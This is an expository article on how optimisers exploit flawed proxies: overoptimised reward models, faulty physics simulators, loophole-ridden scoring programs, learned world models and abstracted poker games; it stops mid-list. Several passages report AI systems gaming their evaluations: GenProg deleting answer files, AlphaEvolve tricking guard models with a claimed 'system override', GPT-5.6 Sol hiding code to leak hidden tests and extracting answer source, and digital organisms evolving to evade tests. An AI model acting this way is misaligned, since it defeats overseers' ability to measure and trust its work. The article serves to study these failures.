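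The clearest reversal is in *Rubric Dropout*, where Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both marked the model's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

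One judge may be stricter than the other, so Yang and colleagues don't draw conclusions from the size of the gap between their scores. But a judge that is always too strict by the same amount lowers the whole curve and cannot make it bend downwards. They concede that the stronger judge's errors might change as the answers change, so they also looked at the answers, which had become repetitive and formulaic.

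Both experiments come largely from Scale AI, use GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and have related training data, so they are not fully independent. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern with different judges, fine-tuned from models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the trained policies eventually got the maximum reward from their own judge, but GPT-OSS-120B scored all of them poorly by the end. With larger judges, the GPT-OSS-120B scores peaked higher and declined later, but they declined with every judge.

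### From gold models to human judgement

The gold model in that experiment, GPT-OSS-120B, was also Mahmoud and colleagues' training judge, and other models rejected between 15% and 28% of the new credit it gave. A gold model is only a better proxy, as answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" in the 2022 experiment illustrate. At n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 30,000, it picked a definition of a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in. The gold model gave that answer 0.55, although a person who knew the riddle would surely have preferred the sponge.

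Gao and colleagues note that human labels can differ from what the labellers want, for example when a robot hand only appears to grasp a ball. Gold-model experiments leave out this source of error because they treat the gold model's labels as correct by definition, so optimisation cannot exploit the difference. The thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o case were human judgements, and optimising for them was part of what went wrong.

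The measured effect may also be too small or too large for other reasons. Reward models built in similar ways tend to share errors, so the gold model may overrate the same answers as the proxy, which would understate the decline. A gold model may also wrongly mark down good answers that are unlike its training data, which would exaggerate the decline. Agreement with people on ordinary answers does not rule out either error. The re-markers used by Mahmoud and colleagues matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another, but average agreement is least informative about heavily optimised answers.

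The evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for any number attached to it. The pattern has appeared with gold models of very different sizes, with GPT-4 comparing summaries, and on HealthBench's doctor-written rubrics, and Rafailov and colleagues cite user studies that also found it. The coefficients α and β, and therefore the location of the peak, depend on the reward model, data and training method. To find the peak for a new model, a developer still has to pay people to compare its answers at several stages of training, and to ask them about more than whether they liked the answers.

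## Faults in hand-written simulators and scoring programs

Fitted scores tend to fail on cases their data don't cover, whereas many faults in hand-written simulators come from the shortcuts that make them fast enough to use. Programmers advance time in small steps, use simple rules for contact between bodies, round numbers and divide space into cells. These shortcuts work well for the motions the programmers had in mind, but they may fail on other motions that an optimiser tries.

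### A spring that gains energy

Take a weight on a frictionless spring, with units in which the mass and the stiffness are both 1. If x is the weight's displacement and v its velocity, its energy is (x² + v²)/2, which in reality never changes. The simplest way to simulate the motion is the explicit Euler method, which treats the velocity and the force as constant during each time step of length h:

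x_new = x + hv

v_new = v − hx

Squaring both lines and adding them gives

x_new² + v_new² = (1 + h²)(x² + v²)

The energy therefore grows by a factor of 1 + h² at every step. With h = 0.1, that is 1% per step. One full swing takes about 63 steps and adds 87% to the energy, and after ten swings the weight has about 520 times its starting energy. Steps a tenth as long cut the gain to 6.5% per swing but take ten times as much computing.

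For a spring that vibrates ω times as fast, the factor is 1 + (hω)². With h = 0.01, the original spring gains 1% in energy per unit of time, while one that vibrates ten times as fast gains 170%. A programmer who tests the simulator on slow movements will hardly notice the error, but a search for fast movement can find it.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of surprising results from researchers who evolve programs and designs. One concerns Karl Sims, who bred virtual creatures made of connected blocks in the early 1990s. Some of his swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which exploited errors in the simulator's simple Euler method. These errors gave the creatures free energy, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

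A better method need not take more computation. If the program updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position, the energy of a weight released from rest stays within about 5% of its starting value when h = 0.1.

### Collisions, overflows and coarse grids

A simple simulator checks for collisions only at the end of each time step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a ball travelling at 50 metres per second moves half a metre between checks and can pass straight through a 20-centimetre wall.

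Many simulators push overlapping bodies apart with a force that grows with the depth of the overlap. This can create energy. Suppose a 1-kilogram body reaches the floor at 2 metres per second, each time step lasts 0.05 seconds, and the floor pushes back with 10,000 newtons per metre of depth. The body can sink 10 centimetres before the simulator detects the contact. A spring of that stiffness stores 50 joules when compressed by 10 centimetres, but the body arrived with only 2 joules of kinetic energy.

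Soft robots evolved by Nick Cheney and his colleagues moved by exploiting an error in the simulator. To save computing, the simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, and the long steps let the lowest cells sink into the ground. The force that pushed them back out made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The optimiser could make the simulator less accurate by changing the robot's design. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

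Friction rules can produce false successes too. Some simulators limit friction separately along two axes, which allows 41% more grip along the diagonal. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a real robot can climb a slope of about 27°, but a simulated one could climb 35° if the uphill direction lay midway between the axes.

A simulator can also fail when a number grows too large for the program to store. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They produced forces so large that the recorded force sometimes rolled over to zero. The simulator then scored the landing as gentle, even though it would have wrecked the aircraft.

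Coarse grids cause a well-known problem in the design of light, stiff parts. Engineers divide the part into small squares and use an optimiser to choose which to fill. Simple calculations overestimate the stiffness of a chequerboard pattern, in which filled squares touch only at their corners, so the optimiser fills whole regions this way unless the software prevents it.

A well-tested simulator can still have gaps. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a trusted model of the forces between them. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The model was presumably accurate for arrangements that carbon takes in reality, and nobody had needed it for others.

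More recent simulators have failed as well. *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, shows a simulated "half-cheetah", a flat two-legged runner. The example is on DeepMind's list of AI systems that meet their specifications in unintended ways. The agent came from *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper Lambert co-wrote, in which an automatic search also tuned the learning algorithm's settings. This search added to the optimisation pressure on the same simulated score. Lambert's essay doesn't explain which part of the physics failed.

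These stories show what can go wrong, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes, mostly from 90 submissions, because they were interesting. The collection probably also favours absurd failures, because a small error, such as a robot walking 10% too fast in simulation, makes a dull story and may go unnoticed.

The reality gap is sometimes small. In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues evolved controllers for avoiding obstacles and seeking light in a simulation of a two-wheeled robot, then ran them on the robot itself. Simulated and real behaviour matched very well when the simulation contained a realistic amount of noise. The robot and its tasks were simple, so the result doesn't show that the same approach would be enough for a machine that runs or grasps.

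### Human players and search programs

Video games are also simulators, and speedrunners, who compete to finish them as quickly as possible, exploit many of the same errors. In *Super Mario 64*, each long jump multiplies Mario's speed by 1.5, and the program caps the result only if he is moving forwards. A player can therefore build up a very high speed by making him long-jump backwards repeatedly, for example on a staircase. The game checks for obstacles at only four points in each frame's movement, so at that speed Mario can pass through barriers.

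The same game's collision routine converts Mario's coordinates to 16-bit whole numbers, which can take only 65,536 values. It therefore treats a position 65,536 units from a point in the level as that point, and Mario can stand at the distant position on an invisible floor. Players trying to finish levels with as few jump-button presses as possible have used these floors.

Search programs find faults by making many attempts and keeping whatever scores well. A team at the University of Freiburg used a simple evolutionary algorithm to play the Atari game *Q\*bert*, and it found two bugs. In the first, which was already known, the player jumps off the platform, lures an enemy into following, and collects the points for killing it without losing a life. In the second, the player completes the first level in a particular sequence, after which the platforms blink and the player keeps gaining points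 without the game advancing. Exploiting this bug raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Developers of the original *Q\*bert*, a different version of the game, hadn't known of the bug after decades of play.

Human players can use their understanding of why an exploit works. Once they know that the speed cap applies in only one direction, they can look for every place where backward speed would help, even if setting it up loses time at first. A search that follows small improvements in score can easily miss such a route because the score falls before it rises. The search has an advantage when the useful actions look pointless, since an expert would have no reason to try them. Language-model agents can do some of both, because they can read a program's code and try thousands of variations.

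### When the scoring program is at fault

A search can exploit the score even if the physics is right. Sims wanted his first land creatures to walk, and he scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that scored well by falling over, which the simulator modelled correctly. Sims had to let the creatures settle before he began measuring their speed.

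The best-known example is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished, but it scored on average about 20% more than human players.

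Software tests are also scoring programs. GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolution, favours versions that pass more tests. In one trial, the tests for a sorting program checked that the numbers it returned were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which has nothing out of order. Other tests compared a program's output with files containing the correct answers. One evolved version deleted those files, and the scoring program then gave full marks to that version and all its competitors. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Such tests are usually adequate for human programmers, who know what the program is for.

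### Mathematical verifiers

Even in mathematics, where a claim is either true or false, a scoring program often cannot check the exact claim. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write and revise programs, and a scoring program supplied by the user decides which to keep. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems and report that it sometimes found loopholes in the scoring. Some arose when a condition had to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, but the scoring program checked it only at separate points.

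For example, suppose a verifier checks a function at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = 1 − 5 sin²(10πx)

equals 1 at all of these points and falls to −4 between them. Doubling the number of points would expose this function, but a faster wave would pass the new check.

A verifier can rule out the trick if it is given a limit on how steep the function can be. Suppose the function changes by at most L per unit of distance and the checked points are h apart. Every point lies within h/2 of a checked one, so a value of at least Lh/2 at each checked point guarantees that the function is never negative in between. The example has slopes of up to 157, so with h = 0.1 it would need values of about 7.9 at the checked points. The test also rejects some functions that are positive everywhere, but an optimiser cannot exploit those rejections to pass a function that goes negative.

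Numerical integration caused a similar failure in the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried. The task was to find a function that maximised a certain ratio of integrals. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing very irregular functions. The integration method calculated their integrals inaccurately, which gave them impossibly high scores. Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. Without such a limit, a smaller error of this kind could have been mistaken for a new record. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, whose integrals a program can calculate exactly.

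They were more careful with a three-dimensional version of the moving-sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can get round the corners of a corridor. Their program divided the object into small cells and counted only those it could show stayed inside the corridor throughout the journey. This gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, slightly below their own estimate of 1.84 but still above the best earlier design, which they put at about 1.77.

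Language models inside a scoring program add another weakness. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to question three guards, some of whom might lie, and then open one of three doors, the best of which hid $110. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would always reveal the best door, but these questions earned an average of only $83 because the models couldn't follow the logic. Clearer wording raised this to $94. AlphaEvolve then began to manipulate the models, and finally reached $110 by announcing a system override that required them to tell the truth. The faulty simulation scored a correct strategy too low and gave the maximum score to one that would fail against guards who followed the puzzle's rules.

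### Coding agents that game their tests

Coding agents now make it hard to measure what AI systems can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

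METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some cases the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats such runs:

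| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The figures differ so much partly because METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by the same factor whenever the length of the task doubles. A moderate change in the results for long tasks can therefore move the estimate a long way. For example, if a model honestly completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks, the curve reaches 50% at about 10 hours. If the model passes another 35% of the 16-hour tasks by cheating, and those runs count as successes, the curve doesn't reach 50% until 256 hours, far beyond the longest task in the test.

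METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Even 11.3 hours could be too high, if METR missed some cheating, or too low, if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. METR also believes the instructions given to a model affect how often it cheats. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's real abilities were not far beyond those of its leading competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

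A later model that cheats less often in METR's tests may not be more honest, and METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Something similar happened in a much simpler system when Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying. When Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones, the organisms evolved to do only some of the time the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed by chance. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment.

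### Faults that carry over to the real system

A surprising result can be valid. Antoine Cully and his colleagues used a simulator to find the fastest gait of a six-legged robot for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They expected no solution for the case where no foot touched the ground, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The gait did not rely on a fault in the simulated physics, so a real robot could probably use it.

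AlphaEvolve, too, once gave an answer that looked wrong but turned out to be right. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants made a certain inequality true for every polynomial whose roots add up to zero. AlphaEvolve searched for polynomials that would rule out the other pairs, but found none for some of them. Part of the researchers' argument needed real roots of equal size, and they had overlooked that an odd number of those can't add up to zero unless they are all zero. They proposed two stronger inequalities, which another mathematician later proved. Of the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 and matched it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

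Testing a strategy in the real system shows whether it is a discovery or exploits a simulator fault. Sims's twitching swimmers would fail in real water. Lambert notes that this gap between simulation and reality gives robotics some protection, because the most extreme exploits don't work on a physical machine. Software has no such protection when the agent trains on the same program that people use. A speedrunner's trick works because the fault is in the real game, and a program that deletes its test files deletes real files.

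A strategy can work in the real system without serving the true objective. The *CoastRunners* boat earned its points under the rules of the game as sold, so its circuit would be a discovery to someone who wanted the highest possible score. The researchers, however, wanted a boat that could race.

Tests on a real system also have to cover the conditions in which people will use the result. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, working directly on a reconfigurable chip without a simulator. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, but it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on quirks in the manufacture of that chip. It even worked less well when he disabled parts that weren't connected to the main circuit, apparently because they affected it electromagnetically. The circuit relied on real physical effects, but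 a manufacturer could not have expected it to work on other chips.

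## Policies trained inside learned simulators

In a learned simulator, a neural network's fitted weights determine how everything moves, so there is no collision rule for a programmer to correct when somebody finds a fault. The simulator's errors tend to be small near its training data but can be arbitrarily large far from it. Developers accept these errors because a learned simulator needs no hand-written physics and lets a policy practise without damaging a real machine.

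The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Developers record a robot or a game while some existing policy controls it.
2. They fit a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. They feed each prediction back into the network as its next input. The resulting sequence of imagined states is a *rollout*.
4. They train a policy to earn a high total reward in rollouts, or have a planner search at each moment for actions that do.
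5. They run the policy or planner in the real system.

Errors enter in three ways. In step 3 the network works from its own slightly wrong predictions, although step 2 gave it only true states. In step 4 the optimiser can move into states that the recording doesn't contain. And if the policy in step 1 was competent, the recording contains few or no failures, so the network can't learn what a failure looks like.

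### Errors that grow along a rollout

In a hypothetical simulator of a cart on a track, each prediction multiplies the existing error in the cart's position by a fixed factor and adds a new error of 1 mm.

| Factor per step | Error after 1 step | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 mm | 20 mm |
| 1 | 1 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.05 | 1 mm | 2.6 m |

Testing single predictions can't distinguish these simulators, and can even rank simulators wrongly. One that added 2 mm of error per step, but multiplied its existing error by 0.95 each time, would have twice the error in the test but be only 40 mm out after 100 steps. Researchers call this build-up of error *compounding error*.

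Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, adapts an earlier bound on how far such errors can distort a policy's value. If each reward lies between 0 and M and the rollout has T steps, the average error in value is at most

M/(1 − γ) × Σ (γᵗ − γᵀ) × εₜ

The sum runs over steps t from 1 to T − 1. For a given state and action, the simulator's error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of each next state, and εₜ is the average error at step t. When the discount factor γ is close to 1, each εₜ is multiplied by about M × (T − t), because a mistake at step t can affect all T − t later rewards. With M = 1 and an error of 0.01 at every step, the bound is 0.45 for a 10-step rollout and 49.5 for a 100-step one.

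This bound averages the errors over the states that the policy itself reaches in the real system, but developers usually measure them on a recording of some other policy. If optimisation takes the new policy to different states, the measured errors do not limit how wrong its simulated value can be.

### The game in which monsters stopped firing

In their 2018 paper *World Models*, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a policy entirely inside a learned simulator of *Take Cover*, a level built on the shooting game *Doom*. The player dodges fireballs and scores a point for each time step survived. The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network compressed each picture into a short list of numbers, and another predicted the next list and whether the player would die. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to train the policy, a small controller.

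The simulator sampled each next state from a predicted distribution, and a temperature setting controlled how random the samples were. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation at each temperature.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
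| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters did not fire, so a policy could survive almost to the 2,100-step limit without learning to dodge. Ha and Schmidhuber also saw policies whose movements stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Raising the temperature added randomness that made these tricks unreliable, but too much randomness made the simulated game harder than the real one.

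Someone choosing the temperature by simulated score alone would have picked 0.10, where the policy did no better in the real game than random play. It took scores from the real game to show that 1.15 was better.

### Rewards for states that cannot occur

Even a correct reward function can mislead a planner if the simulator produces states that never occur. Talvitie illustrates this with a game in which a spaceship shoots at targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, a hit in the middle of a target adds 20 and any other hit adds 10. The simulator predicts each pixel of the next picture from the 7-by-5-pixel patch around it. For some pixels of the target, this patch is too small to include the bullet approaching from below, so after a perfect shot the simulator draws a garbled explosion.

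The rules of the game don't say what a garbled explosion is worth, and more recorded play wouldn't either. The most useful answer is 20 points, because that is what the shot would really have earned. Talvitie therefore runs the simulator and the real game side by side with the same actions, and compares the rewards at each step. If s is the real state, z the simulated one and R̂ the learned reward, the error in value is at most

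Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × E|R(s, a) − R̂(z, a)|

This sum can be small even if every simulated picture is wrong. In the experiments, fitting rewards this way produced good plans from a faulty simulator, while a reward function that was perfect for all real states could lead to catastrophic plans.

The proof assumes a deterministic game and a simple planner, which tries each next action and then continues with actions chosen regardless of the state, for instance at random. A policy that reacts to the simulated pictures could learn to seek out garbled ones worth 20 points, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

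Nathan Lambert and three colleagues named the wider problem *objective mismatch* in 2020. Developers fit a simulator to predict the next state but use it to choose actions. As with surrogates, a low average error doesn't guarantee good choices. Lambert's team showed this by altering a simulator of a balancing pole so that it still predicted recorded data well but led to much worse control.

### An audit of a walking robot's simulator

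*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines this mismatch in the Robotic World Model, a published simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The simulator describes the robot's body with 45 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and predicts them 50 times a second. A policy practises in rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds.

The original developers had released their code, one trained simulator and 200 seconds of walking recorded in a physics simulator. Singh rebuilt the network and confirmed that its outputs and gradients matched the original's exactly. The next stage was to train new simulators, train policies inside them, and test those policies in a separate, hand-built physics model. The work used no graphics processor and ran mostly on a 2017 laptop.

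One experiment compared two ways of training the network. *Teacher forcing* starts every prediction from the true previous state. *Rollout training* feeds the network's own predictions back in as inputs, here for eight steps at a time.

| Steps predicted | Error of teacher forcing ÷ error of rollout training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 24 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 |
| 368 | 5.0 |

Teacher forcing was slightly more accurate one step ahead but much less accurate over the time spans that policies use. Over two seconds, its joint angles were off by 7.0° on average, compared with 3.4° for rollout training. Singh's measurements of error growth explain the difference. In two seconds, a simulator fitted one step ahead magnified a small error in its own state about 3.4 times, whereas one fitted on eight of its own steps shrank the error to about 0.4 of its size. The released simulator doesn't fit this explanation,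 because it was accurate even though it magnified small errors. It had probably learned from about 750 times as much data.

### Falls that the simulator did not predict

Singh trained one policy inside each of three of the rebuilt simulators and a fourth inside the released one. The three policies from the rebuilt simulators had higher imagined returns, between 3.79 and 5.13, compared with 2.07 for the fourth. When tested in the physics model, however, those three fell in all 80 episodes, while the policy from the released simulator fell in 10% of episodes.

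The recording contained no falls, so the rebuilt simulators had no examples of falling. In simulation, at most one of 512 episodes ended in a fall. When Singh gave these simulators the true history leading up to a real fall, they predicted it within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recording as those of the original developers' walking policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released simulator.

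A lack of failure examples can't fully explain this, because the released simulator also failed to predict any of the eight falls tested this way from its own policy. That policy may have done better because it stayed closer to familiar states.

More varied data did not solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million steps in the physics model, some with random motion, and fitted new simulators to them. One predicted the physics better than the released simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But when the original developers' policy ran inside it, the simulated robot fell in 39% of episodes, compared with none in the released simulator.

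A policy trained in another of these simulators learned to end each imagined episode after a single step. At every step, the training subtracted a penalty for uncertain predictions from the reward. This penalty was larger than the reward the policy could get by walking, so the shortest episode scored best. These failures are weaker evidence against learned simulators in general, because Singh later found that the new simulators had used unsuitable scaling and trained on only a fraction of their data.

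### Better predictions and worse policies

In the next experiment, Singh slightly changed the released simulator, which was known to work, by fine-tuning copies of it on data from the physics model. Singh then trained two or three policies in each copy. A walking score measured how well each policy followed commands for speed and direction without falling. The original developers' policy scored 0.942 and standing still scored 0.069. A copy failed if at least two of its policies scored below 0.15.

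| Learning rate | Fine-tuning steps | Copies tested | Copies that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Original | 20 or 80 | 8 | 8 |
| One tenth | 80 | 2 | 0 |
| One tenth | 160 or 320 | 4 | 4 |

All 18 copies predicted the physics more accurately than the released simulator, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them failed. A developer who picked the three copies with the lowest error at either one step or eight would have picked three that failed.

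Accuracy may still matter. Only two of the 18 copies were more accurate 100 steps ahead, which is as far as the policies' rollouts went, so error at 100 steps might have predicted which simulators produced walking policies. The rank correlation between that error and walking was 0.16 in the expected direction, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.65, so the test was inconclusive.

A different check ranked the simulators much better. Singh ran the original developers' policy in each one and recorded how well it followed commands and how uncertain the simulator's predictions were. Both measures had rank correlations of about 0.8 with the walking scores of newly trained policies. However, these measures may only reflect how far each copy had moved from the original, and a team building its first simulator may have no trusted policy to run.

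### Uncertainty that grows too slowly

A later version of the Robotic World Model adds an uncertainty penalty. Five output heads each predict the next state, and the more they disagree, the more the training subtracts from the policy's reward. On the released simulator, predictions with more disagreement tended to be worse, and the rank correlation between disagreement and actual error at 100 steps was 0.90.

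The heads' spread was a poor guide to the size of the errors. If it were a correct standard deviation for normally distributed errors, 68% of outcomes would lie within it, but at 100 steps only 4.6% did. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 one step ahead and by 31 at 100 steps. Because this factor grows along the rollout, developers can't correct for it with a single, larger penalty weight, as they could if it were constant.

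Part of the cause is that the five heads share 89% of their parameters, so they can easily be wrong together. The released code also feeds the average of their predictions back to all five at every step, which prevents their rollouts from drifting apart. Each head separately estimates the noise in the robot's motion, but the training makes this estimate useless. It draws a random value from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then penalises the squared distance from the true value y. On average this penalty is

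(μ − y)² + σ²

Whatever the data, the penalty is smallest when σ is zero, so training pushes the noise estimate towards zero.

The audit has serious limits. It has one author, who worked with AI assistance, and no independent group has reproduced it. All the data are simulated, the physics model is a hand-built approximation, and no policy ran on a real robot. The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground. The policies had little training, and even those from the best simulators in the main comparison fell in 31% to 45% of episodes. All the simulators that produced walking policies were derived from the released one.

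Falls almost never occurred in the learned simulator but occurred in all 80 episodes in the physics model, a difference too large for most of these limits to explain. A badly built physics model could have made any policy fall, but the original developers' policy fell there only once in 80 episodes. The comparison of different checks is much less secure because it rests on 19 closely related simulators.

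### How far ahead to plan

A planner can rely less on a simulator than a fully trained policy does. In *model predictive control*, the planner simulates several sequences of actions, carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. Each new plan starts from the observed state, so the simulator's errors don't accumulate from one plan to the next.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) uses this method with very little search. Its planner takes five action sequences from a trained policy and improves each with one step of gradient ascent. In its main version, it looks three steps ahead and adds a learned estimate of later reward. It makes 15 predictions per decision, compared with 9,216 for a common planner that uses random sampling. On 24 simulated control tasks, its average score was 20.5% higher than that of BMPC, which plans by sampling in the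 same kind of learned simulator.

Spieler and Behnke looked for model exploitation by comparing predicted and actual returns on one task, swinging a two-part pendulum upright. The differences were small, which they attribute to the short horizon and frequent replanning. But this version of the planner scored 147 on the task, compared with 134 for a separately trained policy that acted without planning, and both scores varied widely between runs. Planning apparently gained very little, so the comparison is a weak test of the effects of stronger optimisation. In other tests, looking further ahead or taking more gradient steps sometimes lowered the real score.

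Planning further ahead can also help a great deal. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) studied a simulated robot arm that had to reach the situation shown in a goal image. Its simulators predict a compressed description of the next camera image, and the planner favours actions whose predicted outcomes look most like the goal. Experts needed 16 to 53 steps for these tasks. The table shows how often the planner succeeded with rollouts of 5 and 30 steps.

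| Rollout length | Observing only the start | Observing after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps | 36% | 52% |

The longer rollouts used six times as much computation, but that doesn't explain most of the gain. When Alrasheed and colleagues held the computation equal and let the planner observe every step, 30-step rollouts still succeeded in 47% of episodes.

They then replaced the learned simulator with the real one, which made every prediction exact, and kept the 5-step rollouts. Success was 92% when the target was 5 steps away and 41% when it was 20 steps away. The learned simulator reached 40% at 20 steps, so its prediction errors barely affected success at that distance. The problem was how the planner scored the end of each rollout. A robot may have to move its gripper away from the final position before it can grasp an object, and a score based on closeness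 to the goal penalises that move.

These results are compatible with the theory that favours short horizons. Under the safe-horizon theorem, an imperfect simulator can't badly misrank policies when only a few future steps count, provided that only those steps count in the real task too. A planner that simulates only 5 steps of a 30-step task has to judge the remaining 25 by some other score, which is a proxy with its own errors.

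The best rollout length therefore depends on whether the predictions or the end score have the larger error. With a crude end score, such as resemblance to a goal image, a longer rollout can help even though its predictions get worse. A good end score allows a short rollout, as in *Dream-MPC*, but then the planner depends on that score. On a hard task with a simulated running dog, Spieler and Behnke found that episodes with larger errors in the estimated value had lower returns.

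Another way to keep rollouts short is to bring the target closer. When Alrasheed and colleagues gave the planner intermediate targets 5 steps ahead, its success rate with 5-step rollouts rose from 30% to 76%. Those targets came from an expert's successful attempt at the same episode, and a robot facing a new task would not have one.

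## Strategies computed in a simplified version of a game

Unlike a robot's surroundings, an opponent in a game may look for weaknesses in a policy. Poker is useful for studying this difference because most strong poker programs of the 2000s and early 2010s computed their strategies in a smaller game than the one they played. The smaller game is a proxy that simplifies the opponent as well as the cards and bets.

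### Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, in which one player wins what the other loses. A *best response* to a known strategy is the strategy that wins the most against it on average. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives player one the same average payoff v, called the value of the game. If u(σ, τ) is player one's average payoff from playing σ against τ, then

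exploitability of σ = v − min over τ of u(σ, τ)

The minimum is player one's result against a best response. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability because it averages at least v against any opponent.

### How programmers shrink poker

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and the players bet in four rounds. The two-player limit version, which fixes the size of each bet, has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. The no-limit version, which lets players bet any amount they have, is vastly larger. *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) describes the usual method for such games, which is to build a smaller *abstract game*, compute an approximate equilibrium in it, and use the resulting strategy in the full game.

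Two kinds of abstraction shrink the game of poker. Card abstraction sorts hands into groups, and the program plays every hand in a group the same way. Bet abstraction allows only a few bet sizes, such as the size of the pot or everything the player has left.

Grouping hands by average strength can force a program to bet the same way on hands that should be played differently. Before any shared cards appear, a pair of fours and a suited jack-ten have almost the same average strength, 0.570 and 0.575 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the jack-ten more often ends up either very weak or very strong, so a good player bets the two hands differently. Johanson, Burch and colleagues (2013) found in *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* that grouping hands by the whole distribution of their final strength works better.

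### Finer abstractions that gave worse strategies

*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) tested programmers' assumption that a more detailed abstract game would give a less exploitable strategy. It used Leduc Hold'em, which is small enough to solve exactly. The deck has two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives a private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up a shared card and the players bet again. A player whose card matches the shared card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. In the limit version, bets are 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second.

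Waugh and colleagues varied what each player could see:

- Under **JQ.K**, a player can tell a king from the other cards but can't tell a jack from a queen.
- Under **J.Q.K**, a player knows their own card.
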